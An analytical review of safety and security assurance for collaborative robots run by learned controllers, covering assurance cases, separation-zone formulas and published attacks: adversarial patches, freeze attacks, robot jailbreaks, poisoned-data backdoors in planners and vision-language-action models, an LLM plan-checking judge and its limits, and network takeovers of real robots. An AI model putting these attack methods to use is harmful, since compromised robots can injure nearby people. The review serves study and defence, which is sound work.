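# Safety and security assurance for robots whose learned controllers may be compromised

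## Safety, security and robots run by learned controllers

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from hurting people by accident, while security engineering defends systems against people who want to make them fail or to get something from them that their owners would refuse. In industrial robotics the two fields developed largely separately, with different standards and specialists. For a long time this did little harm, because robots repeated fixed programs behind fences and people stayed out while the robots moved.

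Robots now work beside people, and trained models increasingly choose their movements. A learned controller is the trained model, or chain of models, that turns sensor data and instructions into a machine's actions, so anyone who gains influence over it can influence how the machine moves. A content filter can hold back a chatbot's answer, but as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, it cannot correct an industrial robot that has already disregarded a safety zone. Fences will not always separate robots from people either, because a machine that walks around a building is hard to fence in. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to bring up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed.

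### Hazards, threats and two kinds of risk

Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, define an accident as an undesired consequence of a particular combination of the machine's state and the state of its surroundings. They call the machine's part of that combination the hazard and the rest the environmental condition. For example, if a robot arm is moving to a table to hand over parts while an operator walks to the same table, the moving arm is the hazard and the approaching operator is the environmental condition. Gleirscher and colleagues call the cause of a collision latent while there is still time to prevent it, such as by stopping the arm. Safety functions, the control functions meant to prevent or limit harm, must act in that interval.

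A threat is a possible deliberate act against a system, described by the attacker's aims, access and means. A vulnerability is a weakness that such an act could exploit, such as an unprotected maintenance port or a model whose output changes sharply when somebody puts a sticker on a box. Unlike a worn brake, which will eventually fail in ordinary use, a vulnerability can sit in a robot for years without any effect until someone exploits it.

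This difference shows up in how the two fields compute risk. Gleirscher and colleagues give the traditional versions:

- safety risk = likelihood × severity
- security risk = (threat × access) × (business impact, confidentiality and so on)

The security formula is more a list of factors than something one could calculate, but it shows where safety and security engineering differ. One difference is what counts as a loss. Safety engineers count death and injury, while security engineers count damage to any asset, including trade secrets, reputation and personal data. A leaked staff database is therefore a serious security failure but not a safety failure.

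The other disagreement, which matters more for robots, is about the likelihood term. Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently a sensor breaks, but nobody has a comparable rate for an attacker, who chooses when to act and can wait for the worst moment. So security analysts instead ask who might want to attack and what they could reach.

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) models a welding cell in which a range finder should detect anyone who comes too close. The model's inputs are illustrative, not measured: a 10% probability that the operator enters the running cell, a 5% probability that the range finder misses the operator, and a 20% probability that an undetected approach ends in a mishap. Multiplied together, they give this chain of events a probability of 0.1%. If an attacker has disabled the range finder without anyone noticing,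 the 5% becomes 100% and the probability of the chain rises twentyfold, to 2%. An attacker who could also mislead the operator about whether the cell is running would raise the 10% too. Multiplying small probabilities is reasonable when the events have separate causes, but one attacker can cause all of these events.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety and a security case when the property is security. Because the claim is specific to its setting, a good safety case for a robot in a welding cell shows very little about the safety of the same robot in a hospital corridor.

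The basic parts of such a case are claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument explains why lower-level claims or evidence should persuade a reader of a higher-level claim. Evidence is the material at the bottom of the case, such as test reports, calculations and design documents. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not support.

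Two graphical notations are in wide use. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering community, now defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The safety firm Adelard developed the other and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The two differ more in vocabulary than in substance. One small difference is that GSN has a separate symbol for assumptions, whereas in CAE, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, a claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

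| Part | Name in GSN | Name in CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | The control system is acceptably safe to operate |
| Argument | Strategy | Argument | Go through each identified hazard in turn |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | The fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Assumption | Assumption | Claim without support | The analysts have identified all hazards |

The examples come from SCSC's standard and from a stock illustration that *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) adapts. In the illustration, the top claim that the control system is acceptably safe splits into two claims. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard. The second is that they wrote the software with rigour that matches the hazards. The first claim then splits further, hazard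 by hazard, until each claim has supporting evidence.

All of this depends on the assumption in the last row. SCSC defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and one attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument below it. If the list of hazards is incomplete, the case can be sound for every hazard on the list and still be wrong about the system. Safety engineers are used to this problem when someone overlooks a way for a component to break, but attackers make it worse. An analyst may reasonably leave out a dangerous state because it would take three unrelated failures in the same second, while an attacker may be able to cause all three at once.

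SCSC warns that using the notation to draw an argument does not establish that the argument is true. A diagram can look finished without containing any claim about attackers, so the argument needs changes once attackers are considered.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an operator tells a robot run by such a model to do something, such as hand over a finished bracket.

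At each decision step, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction, and the state of the robot's body, such as joint positions and gripper forces. It then computes a chunk of actions, which is a short list of upcoming commands. The model π0, in its original configuration, produced 50 at a time. Each command is a row of numbers, such as target positions for the joints or a displacement of the gripper. Conventional low-level controllers convert these numbers into signals for the motors. A common type is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which repeatedly compares a joint's actual position with its target and corrects the difference. After the arm moves, the cameras record the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

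Depending on the configuration, the robot may execute a whole chunk of actions before it switches to a new chunk, so for a short time it is responding to a scene that may already have changed. The low-level controller does not protect against a compromised model, because it drives the joint towards any target it receives and cannot distinguish that model's targets from others. Fine-tuning on demonstrations adapts a model to a particular robot, but Kanwal and colleagues note that this does not by itself guarantee movements within the robot's physical constraints or the system's safety requirements.

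Language models can also be used higher up the chain. In SayCan, an early example, a large language model plans by selecting from skills the robot already has, and other software carries out the motion. RT-2, a vision-language-action model, went further by treating robot actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model generates, so that one network could go from image and instruction to action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make the same distinction between models that select skills and models that output actions. An attacker who controls a planner can choose which existing skills the robot uses and in what order, while one who controls a vision-language-action model can direct the movement itself.

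Many recent designs combine the two levels. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes hierarchical systems in which one part of the model predicts an intermediate plan and another refines it into motion. The humanoid robot company Figure AI also uses learning for lower-level control. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system in which a slow layer handles goals and language, a faster one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The third layer is a neural network too. Figure AI says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, which adds that there are no data on error rates. Anyone who writes an assurance case for such a robot first has to find out which layers are learned, because the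 motor control beneath a learned model may be learned as well.

### The separate path that stops the robot

Safety functions ideally run beside this chain and can override it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in two factory cells. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot. When a person enters the outer zone, called the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to the remaining distance. When the person reaches the inner zone, called the protective field, the robot stops. The signal runs from the scanner through an industrial control computer to the brakes, and no learned model is involved.

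How large must the protective field be? Its radius R has to satisfy

R ≥ v·t + w·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the combined reaction time of the scanner, computer and brakes, a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve, and w is a worst-case walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The first term is how far the robot travels before braking begins. The second is how far the person walks until the robot has stopped, and v²/(2a) is the braking distance. C covers measurement error and the part of a body that can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

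The formula holds only if the robot does not exceed the speed v that the engineers assumed, the computer reacts within t, and the scanner reports correct distances. Errors in v are especially serious because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The margins are not large. In one of the cells, the safety distance was 1.744 metres, and Bajrami and colleagues proposed reducing it to 1.435 metres.

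They based that proposal on a camera system that uses a learned model to track where people stand. The system only recommends a field size, which a safety engineer then reviews, and it has no connection to the stopping path. An error in the model can make the recommendation worse but cannot make the installed protection fail. The participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

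### The welding cell

Much of the work on safety and security for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, uses the same example, a spot-welding cell at a company in the United Kingdom. Researchers built a replica of the cell at the University of Sheffield. A robot arm stands between a welding machine and a shared hand-over area. In the cycle described in *YAP* (2020), the operator supplies a workpiece, the robot takes it to the welder, the two machines weld it, and the robot brings it back. The operator normally stays outside, but the cell is open on one side and staff can walk in.

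Gleirscher and colleagues list two possible accidents for this cell: the arm collides with the operator, or welding sparks burn the operator. They identify four situations that could lead to these accidents and assign a response to each. The responses use three operating modes from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stays powered but a safety function ensures that it stands still. Speed and separation monitoring adapts the robot's speed to its distance from the person, as in the factory cells above. Power and force limiting keeps the robot's force low enough to soften an impact. The last column below lists what each response needs to work.

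| Situation | Response | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the hand-over area at the same time | Monitored stop | Detection of the operator; stop logic; drives and brakes |
| Operator approaches the hand-over area while the robot is elsewhere | Power and force limiting, if the robot is bringing a workpiece | Detection of the operator; correct data on the robot's own task; force control |
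| Operator enters the safeguarded area while the robot moves or the welder runs | Welder off; speed and separation monitoring | Continuous, correct distances; correct field settings; speed control |
| Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder work | Welder off; monitored stop | Range finder; stop logic; drives and brakes |

In every row, the safety controller relies on a sensor to detect the situation. Gleirscher and Calinescu's model of the cell has two separate conditions for the situation in the last row. One is true when the operator is at the welding spot, and the other is true when the range finder reads "close". The safety controller can respond only to the reading. In normal operation, the two conditions differ only when the sensor fails, which the 5% given earlier represents. An attacker who can falsify the reading can make them differ at any time. Restarting also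 depends on signals. The robot resumes work once the operator has left, and in the last two situations the operator must also have acknowledged a notification. A false signal at that point sets the arm moving with a person beside it.

Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish functional protective measures, which need control equipment, from intrinsic ones, which do not. A fence is intrinsic, while the interlock that cuts the power when someone opens its gate is functional. Power and force limiting can be either. Lightweight parts and flexible surfaces soften a blow whatever the software does, but force-feedback control does so only while the software is intact. The monitored stop is entirely functional, as is speed and separation monitoring. Intrinsic measures also have limits, because the tool or the workpiece is often more dangerous than the arm, and a soft arm does not protect anyone from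 welding sparks.

The robot in this cell repeats a fixed cycle. Suppose a vision-language-action model chose the robot's movements instead, and an attacker compromised the model. How much of the safety argument would still hold?

How much of the safety argument still holds after a controller is compromised depends on how far the attacker's influence extends. If it ends at the model, and the sensors, stop logic and brakes are separate from the model, much of the argument about collisions is unaffected. The safety function still stops the arm even if the model drives it toward the operator at full speed. But every claim that relies on evidence about the model's own behaviour loses its support, such as the claim that it never released a workpiece too early in thousands of trials. This matters because the formula for the protective field accounts for the movement of the robot and the operator,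 but not for a piece of metal that the gripper releases in mid-swing.

If the attacker also influences the safety functions, the claims about stopping and slowing down are no longer supported either. The operator then has only the protections that work without software, which are a fence if there is one, the arm's low weight, and the chance to get out of the way.

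## Attacks on the learned model: inputs, instructions and training data

An attacker can compromise a learned controller without breaking into the robot's computer. The model acts on camera images and people's instructions, so an attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera or give the robot a hostile instruction. An attacker can also tamper with the model's training data or weights before the robot arrives on site.

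*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on such attacks and the defences against them. It stresses that errors spread, so if a model mistakes one object for another, its reasoning, plan and movement all build on the mistake. Safeguards along the way can miss this because they check something else. For example, an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From bits to atoms*), so a filter for harmful text would let it through.

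Most of the experiments use LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated manipulation tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many papers count an attack as successful whenever the robot fails to finish its task, which is a crude measure for a safety argument. Robots also fail when nobody attacks them, so an attack's success rate means little without the ordinary failure rate for comparison. The measure also doesn't distinguish between putting the bowl in the wrong place and hitting a person with it.

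### Altered camera images

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed to make a model respond wrongly. For robots, the most practical version is a printed patch in the camera's view, which anyone with access to the workspace could put there, though designing a patch that works is harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the responses. White-box access can be easy to get, because many of these studies use openly available models such as OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0. A company's own fine-tuned version may be harder to obtain.

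A self-test of the camera, the model or the low-level controller could pass while the patch is in view, because no part of the robot is broken. The camera accurately captures the scene, including the patch. The model turns the image into correctly formatted commands, and the low-level controller carries them out.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures and tested them on OpenVLA in LIBERO. The robot failed 23.5% of its runs without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. Attack patches raised the failure rate to 86% when made with black-box access and to 100% with white-box access. Measured against the harmless patch, which is the right comparison, the black-box attack itself added about 46 percentage points.

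The black-box attack also needed many queries, by default about 205,000 to make one patch. With a sixteenth as many, its success rate in one series of tests was 49%. A company that hosts its model on a server could notice or limit that much traffic, but it could do little about an attacker who buys the same robot and experiments at home.

Half of the OpenVLA results in this paper are labelled "physical", but they also come from the simulator. Han and colleagues designed the patches for these results with a model trained on real-world data. Their test on a real robot used a Franka arm and one task, putting a slice of bread into a basket, and they do not report the number of trials. When they placed the printed patch in view, the arm made the attacker's chosen movement and then stood still. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

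### Freezing the robot

Standing still is often the least harmful thing a compromised robot can do in a welding cell, but it can cause harm during surgery or in moving traffic. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives these two cases among its reasons for studying attacks that freeze a vision-language-action model. The attacker has the model's weights but does not know what instruction the user will give. The attack alters the whole camera image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. A sticker cannot do that, so in practice the attacker would also need a way to alter the image data.

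Between 60% and 95% of the altered images froze the robot in simulation, depending on the model. On SpatialVLA, a change of one brightness level had almost no effect, while a change of eight levels froze the robot in more than 95% of cases. Wang and colleagues did no physical tests.

The attack uses an altered image to make the model signal that a sequence of actions is complete or that no action is needed, which is a normal output for these models. The low-level controller then has no new movement to carry out. Wang and colleagues note that people can easily mistake the robot's inactivity for standby or a finished job, and that safety monitors may miss it for the same reason.

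Unlike a robot in a monitored stop, a frozen robot is held still only by the model's current output. The Franka arm moved again as soon as the patch was gone. A worker who mistakes the freeze for a stop and reaches into the workspace could still be there when the camera image changes and the arm starts moving.

### Hostile instructions

A hostile instruction can reach the model as typed text, as speech that a recogniser turns into text, or as writing in the camera's view that the model treats as part of its instructions. This requires the least access of the attacks in this section, because the attacker only has to be someone whose instructions the robot accepts, or someone who can leave a note in view of its camera. The instruction changes the goal that the planner or vision-language-action model works towards. There is no fault to report, since a speech recogniser that correctly transcribes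 a malicious sentence is working as designed.

The best-known early examples are the jailbreaks of 2024, such as Robey and colleagues' RoboPAIR, which got language models controlling robots to accept requests they should have refused. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, observe that jailbreaks target a model's internal filters and are often unrelated to any particular harmful behaviour in the robot's application.

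RoboGCG adds text to try to force particular movements out of a vision-language-action model. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it on three such models in simulation. The attack worked about four times in five on OpenVLA, but hardly ever on SpatialVLA and never on π0-fast, a variant of π0. This is probably because OpenVLA divides each component of a movement into 256 steps and treats every step like a word, so a method for forcing words out of a chatbot carries over almost directly. The other two models encode movement differently. The tests used typed text, so they do not settle how well the attack would work through a spoken sentence or a written sign, which would pass through other components first.

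*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences against hostile instructions. RoboGuard applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and removes unsafe plans, while CEE steers the language model's internal representations toward safe directions while the model plans. *PROTEA* also cites the POEX study of jailbreaks, which found that existing defences often miss attacks or block too many harmless requests.

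### Backdoors in planners

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. The attacker must plant it before deployment, while supplying training data, fine-tuning the model or distributing the weights. Someone must then present the trigger, which may be a word in an instruction or an object in the robot's view.

Al Nahian and colleagues studied planners that use a fixed general language model on a central server. Each robot adds a small set of parameters, tuned for its own job, that steer the model's answers. The attacker supplies the tuning data or has access to the tuning process, and needs no access to the robot's hardware or the central model.

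Researchers planted backdoors in planners built on seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When an instruction contained a trigger, the planners wrote out all the harmful steps in 97% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, they behaved correctly at least 99.4% of the time. For each of the five models compared on six household tasks in a simulator, the backdoored planner completed slightly more jobs on average than the clean one, so a buyer who tested both on ordinary jobs might well have chosen the compromised version.

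The high success rates are for written plans, which a robot still has to carry out. Al Nahian and colleagues demonstrated this step with a UR5e arm on a mobile base, a toy knife and a toy hand. The robot's task was to serve an apple, and the triggered plan ended with the knife at the hand. They don't report how many trials they ran, so the demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan but not how reliably.

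### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

A planner's harmful plan exists as text before the robot moves, whereas a backdoored vision-language-action model outputs movements directly. Early backdoor attacks on these models mostly made the robot fail. *BadVLA* (2025), for example, planted triggers in variants of OpenVLA and in SpatialVLA that disrupted whatever the robot was doing.

Making the robot carry out a different task from start to finish is harder, and it matters more for safety because the attacker chooses what the robot does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* by poisoning only 1% of the demonstrations. The attack aimed to make the robot ignore its instruction and place a trigger object on a plate whenever that object was in the scene. They tested four models on all four LIBERO suites, with 500 triggered runs for each combination of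 model and suite. The robot completed the attacker's task in 78% of these runs on average, compared with about 16% for the best earlier method at the same level of poisoning. Success on ordinary tasks without the trigger fell by about four percentage points.

In the most informative physical test among these studies, a model based on π0.5 controlled a six-joint AgileX PiPER arm on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones.

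| Physical trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger: instructed task completed | 50 of 80 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger: instructed task completed | 48 of 80 |
| Backdoored model, trigger present: instructed task failed | 72 of 80 |
| Backdoored model, trigger present: attacker's task completed | 46 of 80 |

The first two rows show why a backdoor can survive acceptance testing. The two models differed by two runs in 80, which is well within chance, so no reasonable test on ordinary tasks would have told them apart. The attack succeeded less often in the last row than in simulation, but that arm was also poor at its proper tasks. When not under attack, it completed them only slightly more often than it completed the attacker's task when attacked. A more capable robot would probably complete the attacker's task more often.

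Huang and colleagues, however, also had full access to the model and controlled how it was trained, so the 1% figure can mislead if it is read as an outsider slipping two bad recordings into a collection of 200. In one simulated setting, their full method reached 86%. The attack reached 69% when they trained the model on a conventional mixture of clean and poisoned data with the same optimised trigger, and only 20% with a trigger they had not optimised. Someone who can contribute data but has no access to the model is in a much weaker position than the headline result implies.

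### A second model that checks the plan

The team that built the backdoored planner also developed a defence, PROTEA, which uses a second language model to judge the planner's output. PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the surroundings. It then checks the plan one action at a time, tracks how each action changes the surroundings, and halts the robot if an action looks malicious. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team presented papers on both the attack and the defence at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

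The record is meant to catch harm that is not apparent from any single step. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it. Altaweel and colleagues tested the defence by inserting harmful behaviours from a list of 91 into 750 ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

The evaluation compared PROTEA with a plain method that shows the judge the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

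| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

PROTEA's step-by-step method did worse than the plain method with these three judges. Looking at one action at a time led them to flag harmless steps as suspicious, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA substantially raised recall for three weaker judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, which caught 79%, 53% and 51% of the harmful plans with the plain method.

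Even the best precision figures would be lower in a real kitchen, because precision depends on the share of plans that are harmful, and that share was high in the test set. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless plans and one plan in 10,000 were malicious, it would raise about 500 false alarms for every real attack, and people would soon stop paying attention to it. Altaweel and colleagues also tested the judge on plans into which they had inserted harm themselves, not on the output of the backdoored planner.

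PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the surroundings is correct. An attacker who can mislead the cameras may be able to corrupt that description. The method also needs a plan made of named actions, which a vision-language-action model that outputs only joint movements does not provide.

### Whether an attack carries over to another model

Most of the high success rates come from attackers who had the model's weights or took part in its training. Li, Zhao and colleagues give the best comparison of how well attacks work when the target is a different model, since they ran many attacks on the same three models in simulation. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites.

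| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in view (TMA) | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Slightly altered image (FreezeVLA) | Robot freezes | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| Added text (RoboGCG) | Model outputs a chosen wrong action | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| Backdoor that disrupts (BadVLA, physical trigger) | Task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Backdoor with a chosen task (BackdoorVLA) | Robot does the attacker's task | 75% | 52% | 48% |

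Attacks through images and text are much less effective on models other than OpenVLA, the model on which most researchers developed them. Disruptive backdoors remain almost as effective on other models, perhaps because the attacker trains the behaviour into each model separately. Li, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, BackdoorVLA, also succeeded in half of its trials on a physical Franka arm.

The FreezeVLA row does not independently confirm the original paper's result, because the numbers match to the decimal and the two papers share authors. For the same patch attack on π0-fast, Li, Zhao and colleagues measured 25%, while Han and colleagues measured 58%. Han and colleagues also found that π0-fast failed 21% of its runs with a harmless patch in view, so the 25% figure may reflect hardly any effect from the attack.

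The table still assumes that the attacker can tailor the attack to each model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, consider an attacker who designs a patch on one model and uses it against others that they have never seen. Their argument for why this should work concerns features, the lists of numbers into which a model's image encoder turns a picture. Suppose that a matrix A converts the first model's features into the target's, apart from an error that the patch changes by at most ε. If the patch shifts the first model's features by Δz, it shifts the target's features by Δg, where

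‖Δg‖ ≥ σ·‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest singular value of A, the factor by which A scales the direction it shrinks most. If σ is close to zero or ε is large, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the inequality guarantees nothing. In their measurements, a linear conversion explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, which leaves a lot of room for error. The inequality also concerns features, not movements, and a robot can still move correctly when its model's features change.

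Lu and colleagues report that their patch transferred consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints, including in physical tests. When Han and colleagues tried the patch on π0-fast, the robot failed 26% of its runs, only five percentage points more than with a harmless patch. Han and colleagues were comparing the patch with their own competing method and may not have made it as effective as it could be. Even so, the claim that one patch works against robots in general needs stronger evidence.

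### What the next camera image changes

A robot takes new images as it moves, so it gets repeated chances to recover from a bad decision. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack that makes the robot move wrongly often weakens its own effect by changing the camera's view. An attack that freezes the robot avoids this, because the view stays the same while the robot stands still.

If a backdoor contains a whole task, new images can help the attacker, because the model has learned that task in the same way as its others and can use each image to correct its course towards the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues found that earlier backdoors nearly always got the arm to approach the target object but often lost control in later steps. With one earlier method on one of the models, the share of runs still on course dropped by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing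 it. With their own method, 90% of runs reached the release and 86% ended with the object placed stably on the plate.

Simple repairs did little against this backdoor. Huang and colleagues retrained the compromised model on clean data and, separately, compressed or blurred the camera images. These measures reduced the attack's success rate from 86% of runs to between 73% and 77%. Part of that small drop may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because each measure also made the robot worse at its ordinary work.

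## Attacks on a robot's software, network and settings

Attacks through images, instructions and training data work only through the model, and their success varies a lot from one model to another. An attacker who takes over the host, the computer that runs the model, avoids this difficulty. They can feed the model false images, change its output before it reaches the motors, replace the model, or switch it off and steer the robot directly.

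The robot's movements then no longer depend on the model's outputs, even if the model refuses every harmful instruction and withstands every printed adversarial patch. Tests of the model therefore can't support a claim about how the robot will move.

Researchers have documented weaknesses of this kind in real robots since at least 2015. Of the nine cases below, two are laboratory experiments that measured how an attack changed a robot's movement or people's work with it. The other seven are disclosed flaws. Researchers demonstrated or reported a way to take control of the robot, but did not measure what it could then do to a person. None of the nine includes a report that an attacker hurt anyone, but attackers have interfered with other industrial machinery. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* cites a 2014 attack that left a German steel mill unable to shut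 down a blast furnace. The Triton malware later reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

### Commands from the wrong sender

The Raven II is a robot used only for experiments, with two surgical arms that a surgeon operates from a console, possibly far away. It is not approved for use on patients and is not the da Vinci system found in many US hospitals (Fierce Healthcare, *Surgical robot hacks*). In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) connected an attacking computer to the network between the console and the robot. Their participants, twenty engineering students, moved rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

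Delays alone made the work much harder. Three participants who needed between 33 and 65 seconds without interference took from 72 seconds to more than 12 minutes when the researchers delayed messages by up to 0.7 seconds. People coped better with altered commands. When the researchers completely inverted the movements of the arms, participants adjusted within about a second and a half and finished the task. Random mixtures of changes, however, made them drop blocks or leave the permitted workspace.

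Nobody could adjust to a takeover. After observing a single message on the network, the researchers could send their own commands, which the robot then carried out while discarding the surgeon's. The design relied on every correctly formatted command coming from the surgeon. The surgeon is in the position of the well-behaved model here, and the surgeon's skill does not help once the robot is executing someone else's commands.

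Bonaci and colleagues also exploited one of the Raven's safety functions. The Raven's software halts the whole robot when a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. An attacker who keeps sending such commands can keep the robot halted and make an operation impossible, even though the stop works as designed. A halt in the middle of an operation can itself harm the patient. According to Physics Today's *Security flaws revealed in teleoperated surgical robots* (2015), there was then no recorded malfunction in remote surgery caused by the network connection.

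The same assumption about commands failed in Aethon's TUG robots, which were already carrying medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. A server in each hospital sends the robots their commands. Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes five flaws, the worst of which let anyone who could reach that server over the network control the robots without logging in. An attacker could move a robot at a chosen speed, cancel its tasks, open its medication drawers and switch off the laser it navigates by. The robots executed whatever the server relayed, and the system's security checks ran in the user's web browser, where an attacker could bypass them.

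Cynerio found several hospitals, in the United States and elsewhere, where the server was open to the internet, so outsiders could reach it without first getting onto the hospital's network. It says that it could control the robots there from its own laboratory. It lists crashing a robot into people among the possible consequences but did not test this. The report therefore shows that an attacker could control a robot's movement, but not whether the robot's sensors would still have stopped it in front of a patient. Cynerio sells security products to hospitals and has an interest in the problem looking serious, but Aethon accepted the findings and changed the product.

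Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes similar flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The design relied on everyone on the local network being friendly. Another flaw let an intruder on that network cut off the real operator and stop them from taking back control. This flaw is particularly damaging to safety arguments, which often rely on the human operator as the fallback when the automatic system goes wrong.

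A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum was enough to command other Shark vacuums in the same region of the company's cloud service. The service assumed that a machine with a valid certificate would act only for itself. Using two vacuums bought for the test, the researcher gained remote control of the second and, on models with a camera, access to its live video. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million machines, about 674,000 of which sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that these machines were visible on the network, not hacked, and that there is no public evidence of criminal use. A vacuum cleaner can do little harm to anyone. But safety analysts usually assume that robots will fail one at a time, and a flaw in a shared cloud service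 could affect a whole fleet at once.

### Changed settings and false displays

A genuine command can still produce the wrong movement if someone has changed the settings the controller uses to carry it out. Quarta and colleagues studied this in 2017 on an ABB IRB140, a factory arm that can carry 6 kilograms and must operate in a cage. They took over its controller's main computer across the network without a valid password, and they describe five classes of attack on robots of this kind.

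| Attack class | What the attacker changes | How far the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Settings that determine how closely the motors follow the planned path | Ran it; the tool strayed from its path by almost 2 mm |
| Alteration of the state the user perceives | The display on the operator's hand-held unit | Ran it; the display showed manual mode and motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with motors on |
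| Alteration of the robot's actual state | The operating mode, the motors or software safety features | Found signs in the code of another ABB robot, the YuMi, that this was possible |
| Production logic tampering | The program for the robot's task | Gained the necessary access; no separate experiment |
| Calibration tampering | Data that the controller uses to work out where each joint is | Prepared the files but did not start the robot, because the attack could have destroyed it |

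A slightly misplaced weld can weaken a car body, so an error of 2 millimetres may endanger people who have never been near the factory, even though it poses no danger to a person standing beside the robot. A safety case for the robot cell would normally not cover those people.

The false display endangers the operator directly. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a 1986 classification that separates impacts from trapping, in which an active robot pins a worker against a machine or a cage wall, for instance during programming or maintenance. Workers have reason to be inside the cage at those times, and they rely on the display to know that the motors are off. The same 1986 work recommended separate safety measures for each operating mode, so a worker who is wrong about the mode will take precautions meant for a different one.

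The attack did not affect the IRB140's emergency stop or the key switch for its operating mode. Both connect to a separate safety board, which is mostly relays and simple circuits and cannot be programmed by users. A worker who noticed the deception in time could still stop the arm, but Quarta and colleagues doubt that a confused operator would react fast enough to a sudden movement.

The equivalent attack would be worse on the YuMi, a collaborative robot that works without a cage. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but judging from its code, the switch between manual and automatic mode appeared to exist only in software. If so, an attacker could change both the mode and the display, and the arms could start moving at full speed next to someone who reasonably thought the robot was in manual mode.

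Force limits on collaborative robots have a similar weakness. ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for each relevant part of the human body. To stay within these limits, the controller needs correct settings for the weight and shape of the arm and whatever it is holding. Quarta and colleagues warn that altered settings could make the robot press harder than the limits allow, though they did not measure this on a collaborative robot.

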